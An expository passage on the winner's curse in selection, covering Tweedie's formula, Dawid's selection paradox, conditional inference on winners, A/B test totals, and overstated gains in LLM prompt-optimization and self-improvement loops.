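Here f is the density of the estimates across all options, which a histogram of them approximates. The errors must follow a bell curve with known standard deviation σ, but the true values can have any distribution.

To derive it, let g(t) be the density of the true values and h the density of the errors. An estimate of v arises when a true value t meets an error of v − t, so f(v) is the integral of g(t) · h(v − t) over all t. The slope of a bell curve at any point equals its height times minus the distance from its center, divided by σ². Differentiating f therefore gives

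f′(v) = ∫ [(t − v)/σ²] · g(t) · h(v − t) dt

Dividing both sides by f(v) turns g(t) · h(v − t) into the probability density of t given the estimate v. The right-hand side becomes the average of (t − v)/σ² given v, which is (E[t | v] − v)/σ². The left-hand side becomes f′(v)/f(v), which is the slope of log f at v. Multiplying by σ² and adding v gives the formula.

Tweedie's formula contains the density of the estimates, f, but not the prior. Where higher estimates are rarer than lower ones, log f slopes down and the correction is downward. More options have true values just below such an estimate than just above it, so the estimate is more likely to come from a lower true value with a positive error than from a higher one with a negative error. Where log f slopes up, as it does over part of Rasmusen's lopsided population, the correction is upward. If the true values follow a bell curve, the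 slope is −(v − m)/(τ² + σ²), and Tweedie's formula becomes the shrinkage formula.

Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines the formula's merits and limits. In the procedure García Rasines describes, the analyst sorts the estimates into narrow bins of equal width, counts the estimates in each, and fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts. The correction to any estimate is the curve's slope at that estimate times σ².

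One of Efron's examples has 5,000 options whose true values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most values are small and a few are large. The errors have a standard deviation of 1. For high estimates, log f falls by almost exactly 1 per unit, so the right correction is to subtract 1, whether the estimate is 5 or 8. A bell-curve prior with the same mean and standard deviation would subtract 2 from an estimate of 5 and 3.5 from an estimate of 8. Very high true values are more common under the exponential distribution than under the bell curve, so high estimates need a smaller discount.

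The method is least reliable at the top of the range, where the chooser needs it most. The highest bins contain at most one option, so the slope there depends largely on the type of curve the analyst chose.

Geneticists can use the formula because they test many genetic variants at once and then report the strongest effects. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, Ferguson and colleagues based a correction for these studies on Efron's version, estimating the density from all the variants together. An alternative method, conditional likelihood, corrects each variant's effect without using the others.

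The pool of estimates must also be representative. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) used 326,060 results from MEDLINE abstracts to put individual medical findings in context. Researchers leave some results out of their abstracts, so a density fitted directly to the reported results would describe what gets reported, which can differ greatly from what researchers find. Chen and colleagues therefore include selective reporting in their model. This is another reason for a company to keep its estimates for the projects it rejected.

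### Dawid's paradox

Many statisticians find it odd that the correction ignores how many rivals an option beat. Frequentist statistics, which judges a method by its performance over repetitions with the true values held fixed, requires an adjustment when the data determine which quantity to report. In 1994 Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesian statistics needs no such adjustment. A posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst picked the quantity in advance or because it came out highest.

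*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation of drug screening. Each of the 1,000 runs had ten treatments, with true effects of variance 1 and errors of variance 4, so the formula gives a shrinkage factor of 0.2. Senn recorded a randomly chosen treatment in half of the runs and the treatment with the highest result in the other half. The slope relating true effect to measured effect was 0.19 for the random treatments and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measured and true effects on average, but a given measured effect corresponded to about the same expected true effect in both groups.

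Someone whose prior states the exact mean and spread of a bell curve of true effects claims to know the whole population from which the treatments come, so the results of nine rivals add nothing. In a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) compares such knowledge to having already seen thousands of treatments, each measured with an enormous sample.

Real knowledge is rarely like this. Chemists often screen a group of related compounds, and if the group is disappointing, its best member is probably worse than it looks. Senn represents this with a hierarchical prior, in which each class of compounds has its own mean and the members vary around it. The total variance is still 1, so the new prior gives the same answer as the old one for a single treatment tested alone. When several treatments from the same class are tested, the results of the others help estimate the class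 mean.

In Senn's numerical example the winner's measured effect is 3, its rivals average 1, the prior mean is 0 and the error variance is one half. The original prior gives the winner a true effect of 2. For ten treatments, the hierarchical prior gives these values:

| Share of real variation that lies within a class | Expected true effect of the winner |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.14 |
| 25% | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
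| 75% | 2.12 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

If none of the variation lies within a class, the ten treatments are equivalent, and the winner's lead over the others is entirely error. If all of it does, knowing the class tells us nothing about a treatment, and the original answer applies. At 75%, the correction is smaller than before, because the rivals' average of 1 suggests an unusually good class, and the winner could still be much better than the rest.

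Even a hierarchical prior doesn't discount a result for being the highest. The other results affect the discount through their number and average. If those stayed the same, the calculation for the treatment with a result of 3 would be identical if it had not been the highest. So the hierarchical prior only partly matches the frequentist intuition.

It also creates a problem that Senn finds disturbing. Data from one class cannot show how much classes differ, so the analyst has to supply that part of the prior from judgment. In this example, the choice moves the answer from 1.14 to 2.12. Dawid, in a comment relayed to Senn's post, agreed that selection can make a Bayesian answer much more sensitive to the prior. An uncritical, conventional choice of prior can lead to conclusions that "you simply should not believe".

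### When news of selection matters

Dawid's argument has a condition attached. Let S be the event that an option was selected, and D the data a person has already seen. If D alone determines whether S happened, then

E[t | D, S] = E[t | D]

In the ten-option example, someone who has seen all ten estimates learns nothing from hearing which option a colleague picked for having the highest estimate, because they could have worked it out from the data. But someone who has seen none of the estimates should raise that option's expected value from 0 to 1.09 after hearing about the choice.

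The selection may also use data that the person has not seen, provided those data have no further bearing on the option's true value. Senn's first simulation meets this condition because, under the original prior, the nine unseen results carry no information about the tenth treatment. When he repeated it with classes of compounds, the lines for winners and for randomly chosen treatments separated. A reader who knew only the winner's own result then had a reason to ask how it came to be reported.

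The difference is starker in another of Senn's cases. A researcher takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the highest group average. On average, that figure overstates the true effect by 1.54 standard deviations of a group average. A Bayesian who sees only that figure must correct for this, because all ten averages estimate the same true effect and the researcher has withheld nine of them.

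García Rasines gives an example in which the need to adjust for selection depends on what is being estimated. A university admits the students of a school who score above a cutoff, and it sees only the admitted students' grades. It can estimate one admitted student's ability without an adjustment, because admission depended only on a grade it has seen. It does need an adjustment to estimate the average ability at the school, because the rejected students' grades, which it hasn't seen, also bear on that average.

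Suppose the prior for the unknown ability has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, grades have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff for passing is 0. The university sees one grade, 0.1. If the unknown ability is that student's own, its expected value is 0.05. If it is the average ability at a school where students took the exam one after another until somebody passed, its expected value is about −0.58, because a weak school would eventually have produced a pass too, most likely one close to the cutoff.

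Selection by someone with private knowledge can be very informative. Suppose one option in the ten-option example has an estimate of exactly 0, and so an expected value of 0. If someone who knows the true values reveals that this option is worth more than 0, its expected value rises to 0.56. If that person instead hands over only options worth less than 0, learning that this option was handed over lowers its expected value to −0.56.

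### When the prior is wrong

Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where the prior should come from. One supposed that a decision maker either has no prior or must produce it by the same fallible process as the estimates. Arbital adds that if the prior or the assumed noise levels contain large flaws anywhere, a search over a very wide range of options will tend to find and exploit them.

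The reasoning is sound, but a small change to the ten-option example shows that a correction that works well among ten options can fail among 10,000. Suppose the chooser believes that every error has a standard deviation of 1, but one option in a thousand is mislabeled and has an error with a standard deviation of 10. Ten options have a 1% chance of including a mislabeled one. Among 10,000 there are about ten, and the highest estimate belongs to one of them roughly 97% of the time. That estimate averages about 15.5. The chooser halves it and expects 7.7, but the option is worth about 0.15. The correctly labeled option with the highest estimate would have been worth 2.7.

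The chooser can partly solve this by including the chance of error in the model. If the chooser knows that one label in a thousand is wrong, an estimate of 5 is still worth about 2.4, but an estimate of 7 is worth only about 0.2, because a wrong label is then the more likely explanation. This corrects only for the kind of flaw the chooser has thought of, and a wider search will also find options with high estimates caused by other flaws.

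Adding more levels of uncertainty does not necessarily help either. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who hosted Senn's post, asked where priors on priors would stop. A reader replied that they need not stop, because when each bell curve in a chain supplies the mean of the next, the variances add. If the total stays finite, the result is an ordinary prior with that variance. If it grows without limit, the prior becomes flat and the shrinkage disappears, which leaves the raw estimate and its bias.

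A flat prior is therefore not neutral. García Rasines observes that a very wide prior, though harmless in ordinary problems, is crucially informative when there is selection. It implies that the true value is probably so large that the estimate needs no correction.

The objection also has less force when the noise is equal and the options share a prior, because an error in the prior's mean or spread then affects only the forecast, not the ranking. Even a rough correction usually improves the forecast. In the original ten-option example the right factor is one half, and any factor between 0 and 1 gives a more accurate forecast for the winner than the unadjusted estimate. Rough priors are most dangerous when noise levels differ widely, as in Yudkowsky's example, where which action wins depends on the prior.

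Arbital notes that a wide search is also less harmful when estimates are precise, errors are shared, or the best options have a clear lead, which are the same conditions that reduce disappointment in general. When none of these holds and the chooser distrusts the prior, they can often measure the leading options again, which requires no prior.

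## Fresh tests and other corrections for the chosen option

A new measurement of the chosen option is right on average if its error has nothing to do with the data that decided the choice. Let c be the chosen option, t_c its true value, w the new measurement and D the old data. D determines c, and the new error is independent of D and averages zero for every option, so

E[w − t_c | D] = 0

A fresh test of the chosen option gives an unbiased estimate of its value, whichever option won and however many rivals it beat, and requires no prior. In the ten-option example, the fresh estimate averages 1.09, while the winner's first estimate averages 2.18.

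The new measurement still has error, with a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.71 for the first estimate after shrinking. Averaging the two measurements gives 1.63, which is 0.54 too high because the first measurement is biased upward. Someone who trusts the prior should instead divide their sum by three, which gives the posterior mean given both measurements. This averages 1.09, the same as the true value, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.58.

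The new measurement is unbiased only if it plays no part in the choice. Suppose the chooser measures the top two options again and takes whichever scores higher this time. If the two are equally good, the higher new score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. The problem is less obvious when the chooser retests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that does well. In both cases, an unbiased figure requires another set of measurements.

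The bias can also build up over a series of choices. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, study building a predictive model one variable at a time, each time adding the variable that most improves the score on the same data. Each step favors variables that scored well partly by luck, so the final score can be much too high even if a single step would have added little bias.

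### Splitting the data

Someone who cannot collect new data can split the existing data, choosing with one half and estimating the chosen option's value with the other. The estimate is then unbiased, but the choice is worse. In the ten-option example, halving the data doubles the variance of the errors, and the chosen option's true value falls from 1.09 to 0.89, which is a loss of 18% of the benefit of choosing.

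Splitting also wastes information, because the first half of the data is still evidence about the chosen option's value. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) derive estimates that use both halves and outperform ordinary splitting.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. This average is right for the options picked using each half, which are worth 0.89. But the option that looks best in the full data is worth 1.09, so cross-fitting understates its value by 0.20. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) describes the same pessimism in cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and holds out each in turn. Holding out one observation at a time removes most of this pessimism, but requires solving the decision problem once per observation. The paper instead proposes a formula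 that approximates the bias after solving the problem only once, using all the data.

### Allowing for which option won

One can also correct the winner's original estimate without a prior or new data. Andrews and colleagues do this by considering only cases in which the same option wins.

Suppose the winner scored x and the runner-up scored y, and the errors are independent. If the winner had scored below y, another option would have won. So among the cases where this option wins and the others score what they did, its estimate follows a bell curve around its true value μ with everything below y cut off. The chance of an estimate above x is then

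P(estimate > x | estimate > y) = [1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((y − μ)/σ)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the winner's error, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. Andrews and colleagues estimate μ as the value that makes this chance one half. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is too high as often as too low. The values of μ that put the chance between 2.5% and 97.5% form a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true value in 95% of such cases.

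The correction depends on the winner's lead over the runner-up. Solving the equation with σ equal to 1 gives these figures:

| Winner's lead | Amount to subtract from its estimate | Length of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.84 | 38 |

An ordinary 95% interval, which ignores selection, has a length of 3.9. When the chosen option wins clearly, correcting for selection makes little difference, but when it wins narrowly, the correction can be very large.

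An option whose true value is far below the runner-up's score can win only through a huge error, and an error even slightly larger than necessary is much rarer still. When such an option wins, it therefore usually wins narrowly, so a very low true value fits a narrow win well. Such an option would hardly ever win, but this can't count as evidence against a low value because the calculation covers only cases in which the option won. The resulting intervals can be so long that their average length is infinite, and Andrews and colleagues report median lengths instead.

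A less demanding goal is for the interval to contain the winner's true value 95% of the time over all cases, whichever option wins. The stricter standard, conditional coverage, requires 95% for each possible winner separately. The difference matters most for a poor option that seldom wins. When it does win, its estimate is far too high, and an interval designed for average coverage will probably miss the true value, but these misses are too rare to affect the average much. Average coverage is enough for an agency judging its general method of choosing, while conditional coverage suits someone reporting on one particular recommended program.

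For average coverage, Andrews and colleagues propose a hybrid method. It starts with a band around the winner's estimate, wide enough that if every option had such a band, all of them would contain their true values at once 99.5% of the time. It then repeats the conditional calculation assuming that the winner's true value lies inside its band, with a small adjustment to keep the overall coverage at 95%. The final interval is never longer than the band, which is about 7 units long for ten options with σ equal to 1. The hybrid estimate is also nearly median-unbiased, with a chance of being too high between 49.75% and 50.25%.

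Andrews and colleagues applied both methods to choosing neighborhoods where poor children later earn more. In each of 50 American urban areas, they selected the third of census tracts with the highest estimates. The hybrid correction reduced the average estimated advantage from 12.25 to 10.27 percentile points of adult income. The hybrid intervals were entirely above zero in all 50 areas, but the conditional intervals were in only 28, because a third of the tracts can be selected in an enormous number of ways. In simulations based on the same data, Bayesian 95% intervals with a bell-curve prior contained the true value less than 1% of the time in some areas and just over 80% in others, because the prior had the wrong shape.

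### The San Jose job-training program

JOBSTART was a randomized trial of job training for American high-school dropouts in the 1980s. Twelve of its 13 sites showed little effect on earnings. At the other, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned an estimated $6,547 more than the control group over the third and fourth years. The standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate's error) was about $1,500. The government then tried to reproduce the program at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135. At the four sites that followed the original most closely, it was −$1,556.

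Andrews and colleagues simulated the trial after scaling down the differences between sites to allow for noise. The winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, so disappointment was likely from the start. The median error was almost $2,000, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. Splitting the data would have removed the bias but lowered the average true effect of the chosen site by $514, about 26%.

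For the actual result, however, the conditional method subtracts only $3 and the hybrid method $2. The runner-up, Atlanta, had an estimate of $2,093, so San Jose led by about three times the standard error of its own estimate. If the program had worked equally well elsewhere, the conditional method implies that the estimate from the 12 new sites should have fallen between $2,609 and $10,449. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the failure, and that the new sites probably lacked something San Jose had, such as close ties to local employers.

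The original report gave significance levels but not standard errors for the individual sites, so they had to infer the standard errors from its other results. The conflict would disappear if the true standard errors were at least 1.72 times as large as the inferred ones, but then San Jose's result would not have been significant at the 1% level, and the report said it was.

A bell-curve prior gives a very different answer. The 13 estimates average $776, and after subtracting the variance due to error, the standard deviation of the true effects is about $1,160. San Jose's reliability is then 0.38, and its estimate shrinks to about $2,950. The result from all 12 new sites is still surprisingly low compared with that figure, but the much noisier result from the four most faithful sites is not.

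The bell curve probably describes these sites poorly. The other 12 estimates vary less than we would expect from error alone, which suggests one exceptional program among a dozen similar ones. San Jose had also done well in a separate trial with single mothers. Both facts are reasons for a smaller discount, but 13 sites are too few to determine the shape of the prior. The $3 correction avoids that problem because its guarantee holds however common exceptional programs are, but for the same reason it cannot take into account evidence that they are rare.

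### Three different goals

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that people who correct for the winner's curse may want different things. One person wants to know what the chosen option will deliver. Another wants to know how good the best available option is. A third mainly wants to choose well. If v_c is the winning estimate and t_b is the true value of the best option, the three quantities are related by

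v_c − t_c = (v_c − t_b) + (t_b − t_c)

Berman and colleagues call the left-hand side (the chosen option's disappointment) the selective winner's curse. They call the first term on the right the global winner's curse. The last term is the regret. In the ten-option example, the averages are again 1.09 = 0.64 + 0.45. No single estimate can be right on average for both the chosen option and the best one unless the regret is zero.

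Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. They measured the true difference between treatments by Cohen's d, which divides it by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. These methods did best:

| Goal | No difference (d = 0) | Small to moderate (d = 0.2 to 0.5) | Large (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate of the chosen option | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
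| Unbiased estimate of the best option | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Accurate 95% intervals | Splitting | Empirical likelihood or hybrid | No correction |
| Low regret | Any method | No correction | No correction |

The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data to imitate new experiments, measures how much selection inflates the winner's score in them, and subtracts that amount from the observed score. Empirical likelihood builds intervals without assuming a bell curve. The table is hard to use because which column applies depends on the true difference, which the experiment is meant to find out.

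Regret depends only on which option the chooser takes. A bootstrap correction applied after the choice therefore leaves it unchanged, while splitting the data increases it on average, because only half the data informs the choice. With 50 people in each group and d = 0.5, a chooser who uses all the data picks the worse treatment 0.6% of the time, and one who uses half picks it 3.9% of the time. In units of the standard deviation of individual outcomes, splitting removes a bias of 0.0035 but adds 0.016 to the average regret, more than four times as much.

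Correcting the estimate can still help someone decide whether to replace an existing treatment, but Berman and colleagues warn that corrections often make estimates noisier. A company might then fail to show that a new version beats the old one even when it does.

### Adding up successful A/B tests

Online companies run many A/B tests, in which they show a new feature to a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. They launch the features that do well and often report the sum of their estimated gains as the total. Lee and Shen (2018) showed in *Winner's Curse: Bias Estimation for Total Effects of Features in Online Controlled Experiments* that this total is too high on average.

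If a company launches a feature when its estimate exceeds a threshold k, the feature adds the following amount to the expected overstatement:

σ · φ((k − a)/σ)

Here a is the feature's true effect, σ is the standard deviation of the error, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The amount is positive for every feature, good or bad, so the errors add up instead of canceling out. Suppose a company tests 100 useless features, where the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points of revenue. It launches the features whose estimates are so high that chance alone would produce them only 5% of the time. It will launch about five and report a total gain of about 5.2 points, although the real gain is zero.

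*Overcoming the winners curse*, a 2024 paper from Amazon, shows that adding up shrunken estimates gives the right total on average if the company's prior is correct. A company can also measure the total in a new test by withholding all the launched features from a random group of users.

### When new data repeat the old mistake

New data are enough to remove the winner's curse when the estimates are averages from a randomized test, because those averages are unbiased before selection. New data are not enough when the estimates come from a predictive model with systematic errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study this problem for policies, which are rules that assign an action to each person. Analysts often fit a model to past results, use it to find the best policy, and then use it again to predict how much better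 that policy will do. In a sample of 55 papers on such policies from the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated the policy with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had selected it.

Fitting a second model to new data may not help. In one of Bastani and colleagues' examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until just below the maximum, then drops sharply to zero. If the benefit peaks at 100 when the dose is 99% of the maximum, a straight line through the origin fits past data well, with a typical error of about 6. But it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, so the analyst chooses that dose and gets no benefit. A new sample from the same range of doses would produce almost the same line, and so nearly the same wrong prediction.

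Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, a task for which researchers had reported employment gains of 22% to 75% from data-driven matching. They built the simulation so that no feasible assignment could change the expected employment rate. Using an algorithm and evaluation method from the published research, they still estimated gains of about 60%. They also estimated gains in most cases with models trained on resampled data, though the size varied with the type of model. The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can produce large estimated gains when there are none, but it does not show that the real matching programs are ineffective.

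Inverse probability weighting avoids the problem by using actual outcomes. It counts only past refugees who went where the new policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to go there. The estimate is unbiased if the past assignments were random with known probabilities and the analyst chose the policy using other data. But with 43 locations, few past assignments match the new policy, so the estimate is very noisy. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a moderate amount of data, enough to fit a convincing model but too little to test the policy it recommends. They shared their criticism with the refugee researchers before publishing it, and one of the teams responded with new estimates, based on actual outcomes, to support the gains it had reported.

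## AI systems that keep whatever scores best

Many AI systems repeatedly apply the rule from the ten-option example without anyone reviewing each choice. A program generates several candidates, scores each on limited evidence and keeps the one that scores best. In a prompt optimizer, the candidates are rewritten instructions for a language model. In a self-improving agent, they can be changes to the agent's memory, tools or code. When a system samples many answers to one question, the answers are the candidates, and a test program or another model scores them.

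Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this step for systems that improve themselves. Unlike the ten-option example, these systems require a candidate to beat the version already in use as well as its rivals, and they often reuse the same test items round after round.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a system runs its current instruction and K rewrites of it on the same n test items. The measured gain of a rewrite is the share of items it gets right minus the share the current version gets right. Only items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect this gain. If these items make up a fraction q of the total and the true gain is Δ, the error in the measured gain has variance (q − Δ²)/n. When q is 10% and the true gain is close to zero, the error has a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points with 16 items and 2.0 with 256.

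Hu and Tang split the measured gain of rewrite k into three parts:

measured gain = Δ_k + c + η_k

The true gains Δ_k follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The error c, with standard deviation e_c, is common to all the rewrites in a round, because the system compares them all with the same score for the current version. If the current version happens to do badly on these items, every rewrite looks better than it is. The error η_k, with standard deviation e_η, is specific to rewrite k. In the experiments, roughly half of the error variance was shared.

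Like any shared error, c does not help one rewrite beat another, and on fresh items it averages zero. Rearranged slightly, Hu and Tang's formula for the top rewrite's gain is

expected overstatement = κ_K · e_η² / √(s² + e_η²)

Here κ_K is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for four draws and 1.54 for ten. With ten candidates and both standard deviations equal to 1, the formula gives a disappointment of 1.09, as in the ten-option example.

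This is the overstatement before the system decides whether to replace the current version. The shared error does affect that decision, because a lucky c can lift even a poor set of rewrites above zero.

### A single harmful proposal

Acceptance can produce a large bias even with no rival candidates. Suppose there is one proposal, and it lowers true performance by exactly one standard deviation of the noise, e. The system adopts it only if the measured gain is above zero, so the error must exceed e, which happens 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is

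E[error | error > e] = e · φ(1) / [1 − Φ(1)] ≈ 1.53e

An adopted change therefore shows an average gain of 0.53e when its true effect is a loss of e. The error averages −0.29e in the other 84% of cases, and the average error across all cases is zero. If e is 5 points, the system records an average gain of 2.6 points for changes that each lost 5.

Making more proposals increases the damage. With four equally harmful proposals and independent errors, at least one scores above zero in half of all rounds. If the test items are fresh each time, performance falls by an average of 0.5e per round, even though every recorded step looks like an improvement.

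### Where to set the bar

Someone who knows μ, s and the noise can apply the shrinkage formula to the measured gain. If the errors are independent with standard deviation e, the expected true gain is positive only when

measured gain > −μ · e² / s²

A bar of zero is right only if proposals neither help nor harm on average. If the average proposal loses 5 points, and s and e are also 5 points, the bar should be 5 points. Halving e lowers the bar to 1.25 points. Halving s instead raises it to 20, because a proposal is then very unlikely to differ enough from the average to be good. If the average proposal helps, the bar is below zero, and some changes that measured slightly worse are worth adopting. An ordinary significance test sets the bar at a fixed multiple of e, whatever the quality of the proposals.

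When part of the error is shared, the other rewrites' scores also matter. If all four rewrites do far better than rewrites usually do, the current version probably scored low by chance. The full formula therefore discounts the gain common to all the rewrites more heavily than the winner's lead over the others.

### What happened in real loops

Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The starting instruction was one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four rewrites. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 items that played no part in choosing which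 rewrite to keep. This measured each rewrite's true effect to within about 2 points.

The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the language model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. By the model's standard, the threshold for accepting a rewrite should therefore have been above zero. With 16 test items, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite in its round was real.

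A second study, which they planned in writing before the first run, compared different numbers of test items, with eight runs for each combination. These are the results, in percentage points, for loops that adopted any rewrite with a positive measured gain:

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Final score minus true accuracy, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Final score minus true accuracy, 256 items |
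|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items raised their own test scores by 12.5 points, but true accuracy fell slightly. More items led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on the other two tasks, where the loops found little real improvement with either number of items.

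On average, the model predicted well how much the gains from changes adopted in the first round were overstated. It predicted 9.0 points with 16 items and 3.8 with 64, and the observed figures were 9.1 and 3.2. For single combinations of model and task, the prediction could be wrong by about 6 points. The predictions were also too high for changes adopted after an earlier one. With 16 items, the model implied that the gains from these changes would be overstated by 9.7 points, but the observed figure was 5.2.

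Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the test items causes this difference. A version that won partly by luck on those items keeps its inflated score, and the next rewrite has to beat that score on the same items. The loop therefore requires a margin of improvement above zero, even though nobody set one. They call this lock-in and present it as a possible mechanism, since they did not isolate it. In a small trial on TREC, drawing new items every round doubled the number of adopted changes and reduced the final true gain from 21.3 points to 14.4.

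### Remedies that did not help

Lock-in may also explain why better acceptance rules were disappointing. Hu and Tang first tested the rules on isolated decisions, each with fresh items. With 16 items, simple acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. A calibrated bar, using μ and s from pilot runs, did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% under simple acceptance.

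Over whole runs with 16 reused items, a calibrated bar ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance, and choosing a rewrite on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the improvement seen in isolated decisions. The calibrated bar did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates of μ and s came from a single pilot run.

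On TREC, a conventional significance test at the 5% level ended 7 points below simple acceptance with the smaller model and 12 points below with the larger. With 16 items, it hardly ever adopted a change, so it missed even the large early improvements. *PACE* (2026) proposes a test that limits the chance of adopting any one useless change and lets the system stop checking early. As published, it requires at least eight more wins than losses against the current version, which rarely happens with 16 items.

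Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the choices. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still typically wrong by about 6 points.

### Larger systems

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in GEPA and MIPROv2, two widely used prompt optimizers, when running them with newer Qwen models. With 16 validation items, GEPA's apparent gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points and its real gain was 1.2. On TREC, the apparent gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points. But the instructions GEPA found were about equally good either way, because scoring on fewer items left room for roughly ten times as much search.

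GEPA uses these scores internally, and its developers reported results on separate test sets. By contrast, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) lists the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, as having no strict holdout, because its full scores include tasks used in the search.

Noise can also be so large that selection achieves almost nothing. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied seven self-improvement methods and six models in more than a thousand runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, they tested whether common selection methods could pick the better of two pieces of written guidance for the agent. Choosing by one run's score was right 49.7% of the time, and language-model judges were right 45 to 49% of the time. Useful candidates did exist, since the best of 100 for each task raised success by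 about 3 points more than expected from luck alone, but the usual tests could not detect differences that small.

The same noise affects comparisons between methods. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 published results in which new methods led their strongest competitors by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance. On Terminal-Bench, a comparison with one run per method would identify the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The winner of such a comparison is itself a selected option, so its measured lead is probably larger than its true lead.

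Trying several times can work better than revising the system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, let agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and two GPT-5.4 models revise their own harness (the prompts, tools and code around the model). Without access to the tests, these agents solved 67.4% of Terminal-Bench tasks on average, compared with 68.2% for the original harness. The original harness solved 72.3% when the model made five attempts and chose one. Revision did help in long games, which give more detailed feedback.

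### Choosing one answer from many

Coverage, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is right, keeps rising with N. But the system has to submit one answer, and the accuracy of that answer can level off far below coverage. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), majority voting stays near 43% accuracy on a set of math problems while coverage reaches 98%.

Iyengar also derives an exact formula for a checker that accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Any given answer is accepted with probability A = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of being right is

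(τp / A) · [1 − (1 − A)^N]

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts anything at all. Drawing more samples raises only the second factor, so accuracy can never exceed the first. That ceiling depends on the answers as well as the checker, just as the best bar for a rewrite depends on the average quality of rewrites. For a checker that judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly, the ceilings are:

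| How often the model answers correctly | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect of such errors directly. A model with one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K problems, and Hou reversed a random share of an accurate checker's verdicts before choosing an answer:

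| Verdicts reversed | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| 10% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21.1% |
| No selection | 20.9% |

A checker that is right 90% of the time thus loses 43% of the benefit of choosing. Hou attributes this to picking a single top candidate when the leading scores are close. Because the verdicts are only yes or no, Iyengar's formula gives a more specific explanation, which is that most of the accepted answers on hard problems are wrong. If the problems' difficulty follows a beta distribution fitted to the first and last rows of the table, the formula gives about 52% when 10% of verdicts are reversed and 32% when 30% are, close to what Hou measured.

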